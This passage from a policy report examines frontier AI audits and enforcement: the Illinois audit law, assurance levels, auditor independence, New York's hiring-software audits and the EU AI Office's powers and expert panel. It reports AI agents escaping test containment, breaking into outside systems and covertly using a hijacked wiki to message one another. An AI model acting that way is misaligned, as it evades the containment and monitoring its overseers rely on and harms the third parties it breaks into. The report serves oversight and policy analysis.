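In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes each material deviation with its explanation and rationale, and recommends ways to improve compliance. The report also needs a detailed assessment of internal controls, the arrangements that make people keep the company's promises. For example, a framework may give a safety officer the power to delay a release. The auditor would look for evidence that the officer received the test results in time, had used the power or could have, and didn't report to someone whose bonus depended on the launch. Because a developer can comply for a year by luck, this assessment is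 the best guide to whether it will comply the next year. The auditor must also disclose its methods, the kinds of information it reviewed, and its staff and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. The agency and the Attorney General can request access, but only "with redactions". Elsewhere, the legislators exempted unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so they evidently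 expected the state to obtain some. The Attorney General could presumably demand one in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, and that reason might be in the redacted text.

The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have the audit done, fails to publish or send the report, misleads the public, or breaks its own framework. A critical report isn't an offence in itself, but the auditor's list of deviations is an obvious starting point for a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless or false report.

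For now, federal audits depend on companies' promises. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, several large technology companies pledged independent external auditing. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that it lacks effective enforcement. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had joined Consumer Reports and other groups in asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits.

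### Keeping promises that may be too weak

Because developers write their own frameworks, an Illinois audit can show that a company kept its promises but not that the promises were adequate. Consider two companies whose models are equally capable:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold in the framework | 45 of 50 laboratory problems | 25 of 50 |
| Who must run the test | Company staff | An outside laboratory, with 20 working days |
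| Model's score | 40 | 40 |
| Safeguards required at that score | None | Block 98% of dangerous requests; retest every three months |
| What the company did | Everything it promised | Gave the laboratory 12 days; ran one retest five weeks late |
| Auditor's finding | Full compliance | Two deviations |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | None | $1 million |

Suppose that criminals send each model 1,000 requests of this kind in a year, and that each model answers 80% of them correctly unless a safeguard blocks the request. Company A's model gives

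1,000 × 0.80 = 800

correct answers. Company B's gives

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 16.

The late retest could have mattered because the safeguard might have weakened during those five weeks. If it had blocked only 90%, Company B's total would have risen to about 22. Company A's model would still have given criminals roughly 36 times as much help, even though Company A would have had the better audit report.

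A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Company B could replace "every three months" with "periodically" and have nothing to explain next year. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but Illinois could not refuse the change. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has already abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it.

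ARI adds that no law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is true of the three states' laws, but the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks. However, the Act's code of practice lets developers decide which risks are acceptable.

The Illinois approach has a reasonable defence. Legislators don't know whether the right threshold is 25 problems or 45, and a wrong number in a statute could last for years. A developer that has to follow its framework will also write it more carefully, and audited frameworks are easier to compare than press releases. But the law doesn't require anyone to compare them. The Illinois auditor's recommendations concern only how the developer can comply better, so an auditor who thought Company A's threshold absurd would have no duty to mention it. A legislature could easily fix this by requiring a separate opinion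 on whether and where the framework is weaker than those of other developers.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues that proposed an accreditation scheme, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels help distinguish audits that report the same finding after different amounts of work. For example, two auditors might both write "we found no material deviations", one after reading documents for three weeks and the other after spending six months checking logs and interviewing engineers.

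| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; chain of thought; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in policies and safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
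| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computation and decisions; past incidents; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Full access to all models, training data and relevant communications; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
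| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all systems; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In the paper's sample conclusions, an AAL-1 auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. In the Company B example, an AAL-1 auditor might never discover that the laboratory had only 12 days, because the company's documents could still list 20.

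Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A developer that skipped its first Illinois audit would risk a fine about as large as the cost of a fairly thorough audit. Most companies would still rather pay an auditor than be sued in public, but the fine gives them little additional reason to do so.

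The paper rates the best practice at the end of 2025 as AAL-1, and counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. Most outside assessors had only the access ordinary customers get. They studied models far more often than companies' decisions or safety culture, and they rarely reassessed a system after the company updated it. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. METR's pilot with four developers' internal models in early 2026 was a step towards AAL-2.

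The expected dates for the higher levels are somewhat doubtful. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began at once. AAL-4 would need hardware that can prove what it computed, and auditors would have to destroy samples of that hardware to look for tampering. This is unnecessary for checking whether a company held a meeting before a release, but it might be worth the cost for a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

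The Illinois act doesn't specify an assurance level. It requires a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, which is hard to write without the interviews and decision records of AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement may not count as an audit under other professions' standards, which could matter because the act refers to generally accepted auditing standards. But a developer could still hire a firm that reads policies for three weeks and signs the report, and only the Attorney General could challenge it. Illinois's agencies could reduce the uncertainty before 2028 by publishing what evidence they expect a report to be based on.

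A yearly schedule also suits some findings better than others. A finding about who can stop a release may hold for a year, but one about a safeguard can become wrong within days, when the company updates the model. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding so that it lapses when, for example, the developer replaces the model. They also propose a new review after a major release or serious incident.

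### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, a developer chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result stops the crudest form of pressure, but the auditor still knows that the developer may not rehire it after a harsh report.

Financial auditors have long faced the risk of depending on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as examples of what can result. The risk is greater in frontier AI because there are so few clients. The international ethics code for accountants treats a listed client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees two years in a row. A firm with clients of equal size needs at least seven to stay under 15%. If the Illinois act covers ten developers, a firm that audits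 only those developers would need most of them as clients. Large accounting and testing companies could easily stay under the limit, but most of the people who understand frontier models work elsewhere.

Alternatively, a regulator could assign the auditor and a common fund could pay. The best evidence for this arrangement comes from a two-year experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

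The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from assignment and how much from the repeated measurements. Measuring smoke again is also easier than reconstructing why a company released a model. Still, a second auditor could repeat a sample of the checks in an AI audit by rereading the same logs and interviewing the same people.

Illinois already has part of this system, since each large developer must pay a share of the state's cost of administering the act from 2027. If ten developers also paid $1.2 million each for audits, the fund would have $12 million a year, enough for ten audits at AAL-2 and some repeat checks. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the audit payment would be about 0.24% of revenue. Developers could fairly object to giving their secrets to a firm they didn't choose, but the state could let them reject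 a nominee for a stated conflict of interest. The harder problem is that the agency would need someone who can judge which firms are competent.

The government could also license private verifiers and let them compete for developers' business. Competition could bring in expertise faster than a government could recruit it, and verifiers might find better methods. But developers are the customers, and they may prefer lenient verifiers. The licensing body would have to inspect the verifiers' work and withdraw licences, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron, supervises the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. For AAL-3, they would also bar the audited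 company from paying the auditor.

In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposes starting with government examiners and adding accredited private verifiers only once there is a market that can resist capture. This order seems right because a regulator that has done audits itself can tell when a private firm has done one badly.

### Examiners who work inside the company

A yearly audit takes place after a company has made most of its decisions. A federal proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put a team of examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to the company's facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company is still building a model. The proposal lists no sponsor, so it is unclear who would introduce it in Congress.

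Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would first have six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners would then compare Company A with a government threshold instead of its own, which would remove the main weakness of the Illinois audit. Six months is very short, though, given that the EU's standards committee needed 41 months for a document about quality management.

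The proposal borrows from the oversight of banks, nuclear plants and Pentagon contractors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant and normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. Bank supervision is a less encouraging example. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, and they had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. An examiner inside an AI company would need the power to stop work, or at least to alert someone who has it. The proposal assigns examiners to address risks before they become threats, but doesn't specify whether they could block a release. Its penalties appear under the rules for military and intelligence AI, so it is unclear how far they apply to ordinary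 products.

ARI has described how such a system might work at an imaginary developer called Unicorn. Unicorn notifies the government forty-five days before it wants to use a new model internally. The resident examiners have already known about the model for months. A separate team from a national laboratory then tests it. Each specialist on the team studies one kind of risk at every developer. This division of labour is sensible because residents learn how a company really makes decisions, while visiting specialists can compare developers and depend less on the goodwill of a developer's staff.

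Brundage and colleagues prefer private audits under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that one institution shouldn't hold too much power over AI. The recent turnover at CAISI supports both points. The case for government examiners is strongest for decisions that a developer can't reverse after a yearly report, such as whether to let a new model work unsupervised on its own systems. Private auditors can check most other decisions.

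### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has shown that a law can require audits and still produce very few. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use software that scores or ranks job applicants only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the employer may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

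In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues published a study in which 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices required by New York City's rules on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit. The rules cover only tools that replace human judgement or count for more than any other factor in it. Each employer decides whether its tool does this, and doesn't have to explain a decision that it doesn't. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether employers that had posted nothing were outside the law or ignoring it, a result they called "null compliance".

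In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. When the auditors made test calls about such tools to the city's hotline, three-quarters never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

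The Illinois act avoids some of these mistakes. It covers a handful of companies instead of thousands, and defines them by revenue and computation instead of the role that software plays in a decision. From 2027, every large developer must file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can compare that list with the published audits to see which audits are missing. Developers must also send each redacted report to the state, whereas New York employers only post theirs online.

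A company could still wrongly claim that its training run stayed below the threshold. More importantly, the Illinois agency could receive audit reports without reading them. It must send legislators an annual report on incidents from 2029, but the act doesn't require it to examine or discuss the audits. In one case, a department found one problem while other officials found 17 in the same documents. Illinois should have someone redo part of at least one audit each year, because companies choose their own auditors and reports that find no problems would otherwise be hard to interpret.

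### Whether there will be enough auditors by 2028

The number of people required is smaller than it may seem. If an AAL-2 audit takes six people five months, it uses

6 × 5 / 12 = 2.5 person-years

of work, and ten developers would need 25. At $400,000 per person-year, including overheads, each audit would cost $1 million, which matches the estimate from Brundage and colleagues. If every developer wanted its audit in the same five months after the end of the year, the auditors would need 60 people at once. The accounting profession could supply 60 people from one floor of an office building.

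Few of those accountants could judge whether a test of a model's biological abilities was any good, or whether the developer had elicited the model's best performance. The people who can judge this are in demand for testing before release, the EU's external evaluations and developers' own safety teams, which pay much more. Many of them used to work for a developer and still own its shares. The Illinois act bars financial interests between the developer and the audit firm, but only requires the auditor to disclose conflicts involving individual staff. A strict firm would exclude a former employee with $2 million in a client's shares, and might then have nobody who understands that client's systems.

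The most plausible auditors are teams that combine an accounting or testing company with a few specialists. The company would supply procedures, insurance and enough other clients to survive losing one, and the specialists would supply judgement. Brundage and colleagues expect such subcontracting. The arrangement works only if the specialists can record their disagreements in the report, because the lead auditor who signs it also manages the client relationship.

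By 2028 there will probably be enough firms willing to review ten developers' documents, but there may not be enough independent specialists to do ten good AAL-2 audits, especially if other states copy the law. Illinois can find out a year early from a trial audit. California has required developers to publish their frameworks since January 2026, so an audit team could practise on one in 2027 with a willing developer, then publish how many people and days it needed and which records it requested but didn't get.

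## Enforcing the rules with the help of outside experts

An auditor in Illinois will be able to list the promises a developer broke, but the Attorney General has to take the developer to court before it faces any consequences. The EU has given more of this work to one institution, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to question developers of general-purpose models and test their models, and the Commission can order changes and impose fines. The Office has only about 40 specialists in AI safety, so it gets much of its expertise from outsiders, chiefly the 60 members of the EU scientific panel.

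### The AI Office's powers in order of use

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers, which escalate from a letter to a fine. The EU AI Act sets a condition for each step.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, model reports and other evidence of compliance | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
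| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Test it, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | The information must be insufficient to judge compliance, or the Office must be investigating a systemic risk |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk | Before it can demand that a developer reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
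| Restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and can answer the preliminary findings |

Suppose a developer writes in its model report that outside testers found no dangerous hacking ability, and the AI Office doubts that the testers tried hard enough. The Office can ask for the transcripts and the number of hours the testers had. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Office can test the model itself, including a version with fewer safeguards. If its tests reveal a serious risk, the Commission can require better protection and, as a last resort, take the model off the EU market.

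The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access or orders measures. If the developer offers good enough commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often settle without a finding that they broke the law. A settlement could bring in new safeguards within months, but it would leave disputed points of law undecided, including the most important one at the moment, which is whether the Act covers internal testing at all.

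The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €50 million could owe up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate. Illinois can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation, whatever its size. The Commission can also impose fines before the last step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it can fine a developer for supplying incomplete information or refusing corrective measures.

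A fine is unlikely to come soon. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, as the nearest precedent. The Commission opened several cases in the first year after that law's main duties began but issued no fines that year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, by which time the developer would probably have retired the model.

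### Who does the evaluating

Counts of the evaluation staff differ a little. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's figures of 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the compliance team, out of 145 staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40. All three counts of evaluation staff are far below the 100 that the chairs of the code of practice had asked for.

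The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office also has to compete with developers and testing laboratories for the same few specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes this problem but also reports that the Office has attracted some excellent technical people, especially to the safety unit.

Whether 38 people are enough depends on what they try to do. If ten developers each released three models with systemic risk in a year, the team would receive 30 model reports, or one every eight working days. It could read them all but could not seriously evaluate every model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, therefore told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems right, as long as someone else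 watches for dangerous models from less prominent companies.

### The EU scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, later than it had planned (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) had reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the Commission's own powers began. The panel had not yet been appointed for the first ten months of that year, so it could not send any alerts during that time.

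The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the expert panel. After a public call, the Commission chooses up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. It must try to include at least one national of each EU member state and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and may take no more than three from any one of them. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries, so a full panel can have up to 12 members from elsewhere. The European Commission lists 11 members from other countries, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Miles Brundage from the United States, and at least one from each of the 27 member states. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

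The regulation is stricter about conflicts of interest than the UN panel's founding resolution. During their term, members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including those of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. Owning shares in a developer doesn't automatically disqualify someone, but anyone can look up whether a member owns them.

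The rule on contracts covers the expert's own contracts but doesn't mention those held by the expert's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. If everyone in that position were excluded, the panel would lose many of the people who have tested a frontier model, so it makes more sense to keep them off tasks about their organisation's clients. The secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is responsible for this.

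Another kind of overlap is harder to manage by assigning tasks carefully. Bengio and Matthias Samwald helped write the safety chapter of the code of practice and now advise the office that checks whether companies follow it. They know what each clause was for, but may find it hard to see weaknesses in their own text. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate of Oxford as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, and the same name appears on the panel's list. An adviser with both roles could speed up communication between the panel and the office, but he would also be helping the panel warn an office he advises.

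Sixty people are too many to write a report together, so the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead a task, and two contributors. It chooses them in consultation with the chair, for their expertise, availability and lack of conflicts of interest, and pays them for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members may also start work on their own initiative, such as preparing an alert, but the regulation covers only their expenses for this, and they would probably have to do it in the evenings, around full-time jobs.

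### A qualified alert in numbers

The panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must identify a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the reasons for concern.

The European Commission requires a simple majority "of the members" for the panel to issue an alert, so at least 31 of its 60 members must vote in favor. For example, three members might download an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little below the threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and find that it is unusually good at breaking into hospital systems. If they proposed an alert and 28 members voted for it and 12 against, it would fail despite having 70% of the votes, because the 20 members who didn't vote would have the same effect as votes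 against.

The panel's rules of procedure could soften this, since they may provide for a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. If that applied to alerts, the same 28 supporters and 20 silent members would count as 48 in favour. The secretariat must publish the rules, so outsiders can check which method the panel uses.

Suppose the three members run more tests and win a second vote with 33 in favour, and the panel sends the alert on 15 March 2027. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a *complete* alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require measures. On 26 March it asks for more detail about the test set-up. The two weeks start when the members supply this on 9 April, so the decision is due on 23 April, 39 days after the panel sent the alert. The regulation doesn't limit how many times the Office may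 ask for more detail. If the Office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't oblige it to explain why.

Panel members can test an open-weight model without asking anyone, but they may need documents first if only the developer holds the model. Under a separate rule, at least a third of the members, 20 out of 60, must authorise the rapporteur to ask the Commission to demand the information. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without it and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office again has two weeks, but here it must give reasons if it refuses.

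If the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read what the developer sends. The other 57 members would then have to vote on an alert whose main evidence they couldn't see. Limiting access protects trade secrets, and instructions for defeating a safeguard shouldn't go to all 60 members. But a cautious member who hasn't seen the evidence has a good reason to abstain, and each abstention makes it harder to reach the required 31 votes.

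A high threshold is defensible, because an alert could badly damage a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong. But a better rule would require a majority of the votes cast and a minimum turnout of 30 members. The 28 to 12 vote would have passed under that rule, and no small group could have issued an alert alone. The Office should also have to give reasons when it closes an alert, as it must when it refuses the panel a document.

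### The first autumn of enforcement

The main events between August and December 2026 were these:

- **24 August.** The AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.
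- **1 September.** The Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies and described them as a step before any formal investigation (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)).
- **9 October.** The EU scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about models that had escaped control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.
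- **14 October.** Virkkunen spoke about the requests in Dublin, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins.
- **23 November.** The panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person.
- **4 December.** Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, as Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, recounts.

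The earlier date for the first requests is more likely to be right. Mätzler represents developers and has seen the letters' effect on them, and Borak (2026) was already reporting on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some accounts put the first requests at the end of August because Virkkunen announced them in a LinkedIn post on the weekend of 29 August.

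Sources differ on what the 30 companies were asked. A Commission spokesperson said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The testing company Nemko describes the copyright requests to more than 30 companies as a separate set. If so, fewer developers may have had to answer questions about security. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models. They covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape, as well as external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

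OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

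These would be good questions at a hearing. Asking for *all* cases is particularly useful because a company that leaves one out risks a fine if the omission is discovered. The panel had also warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be unreported. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had reached the systems of three companies during a test, but the accounts of the October requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

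The Commission's report on the panel's work between 9 October and 23 November mentions no qualified alert. That doesn't quite prove the panel hasn't issued one, since the regulation requires the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations but doesn't list alerts. There was also little need for an alert about OpenAI or Anthropic, because the AI Office was already investigating and members could add questions to its letters without getting 31 votes. An alert would be more useful for a model that EU officials hadn't noticed.

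At the November meeting, members divided the panel's early work into evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and wider social risks, weapons, and loss of control. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced any model evaluations or corrective measures.

### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to deal with Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and OpenAI mainly blames a prototype it never released.

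Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a company puts something on the market, and that it contains little about a product that gets out before the company releases it.

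The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial that somebody deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. The exception does not seem to cover this case, because OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside the test environment.

The Commission has offered two arguments, which have different consequences. It told Tech Policy Press that developers' duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Some of the Act supports this, such as the duty to notify the Commission of a very large training run, which can begin months before release. The preamble also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. But the same paragraph of the preamble says that duties on models should apply once the models are on the market,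 and a preamble can't override an article.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." On this view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

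The narrower argument is easier to reconcile with the research exclusion, but it makes liability depend on luck. Suppose two developers have the same faulty containment, and one's agent breaks into a company with customers in Lyon while the other's breaks into a company that serves only Brazil. The AI Office could pursue only the first developer, although both were equally careless. It also couldn't require either developer to fix the containment beforehand, when a fix would do the most good. Under the lifecycle argument it could, but very little of the research exclusion would remain for the largest models.

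The Commission may be able to avoid this question in OpenAI's case. Stan reports that one of the two models in the break-in was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which was already on sale. The duties to assess risks and report serious incidents clearly apply to a released model. OpenAI could reply that the prototype did most of the damage and that the test removed Sol's usual safeguards. Still, a case based on Sol is much stronger than one based on a theory about prototypes, and a sensible investigator would start with it.

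Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, does nothing about a prototype that was never placed there. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Legislators could settle the main point more reliably by amending the Act to cover internal use above a given level of computation.

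### Finding out from somebody else

Critics also complained that Brussels seemed to know and say little. In late July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, said that Europe's response to the first autonomous break-in on record "has been silence". Asked on 1 September about the incidents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission took them very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but he gave no details of those discussions.

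The silence is partly excusable, because the Commission had no power to compel answers until 2 August. The more serious weakness is that it mostly relies on developers to tell it about incidents, and they don't always do so. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report, which the Act required, on the agents that reached RubyGems in May. That acknowledgement also counts against the argument that the Act does not apply inside the laboratory, since it shows that the Commission already treats one such escape as reportable.

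Outside researchers sometimes make an incident public before the developer does. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers disclosed the case, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, and that OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission. Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, but said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company will take.

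The date matters because the Act requires a prompt report, and the code of practice sets deadlines that depend on the kind of harm. But nobody has shown that the wiki agents stole or damaged anything, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any did. Regulators should want to hear about a model that escapes and does no harm, since they get a warning without the harm. The code could easily add a deadline for reporting any escape from a test environment, even if it does no damage.

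The AI Office has opened a confidential tool for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a developer's models, neither of which depends on the developer being candid. These tools might not have caught the wiki, which outsiders found on the open internet. The panel could help by collecting outside reports of escapes. Its members already follow such research, and making this a standing task would require only a rapporteur and two contributors.

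### Enforcement in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the public can't yet judge how well it works. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those reports from public records requests. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting on 1 January 2027. Until then, the public has no official count of the reports, and even the summary won't identify the companies that sent them. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the law, but a lawsuit to do so would be public.

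The law's definitions may matter more than the number of reports. After the wiki affair, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that none of the American transparency laws would apply to such incidents. He wanted legislators to expand the laws instead of relying on OpenAI's promised voluntary framework for disclosing incidents. Johnston is probably right about the wiki, because nobody has shown that it caused any harm. His claim is more doubtful in the Hugging Face case, because California's rules cover some kinds of deception.

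The American actions that did become public rely on older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI companies. On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents, according to Axios reporting listed by Bot Mutiny. A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

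These cases could produce documents and perhaps damages, but they are unlikely to settle whether the developer's tests were adequate. A consumer agency looks at whether a company deceived or harmed its customers, and a court hearing a hacking claim looks at who is responsible for a break-in. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General could ask whether the tests were adequate if the company broke its own framework, but has no permanent panel of experts to help write the questions.

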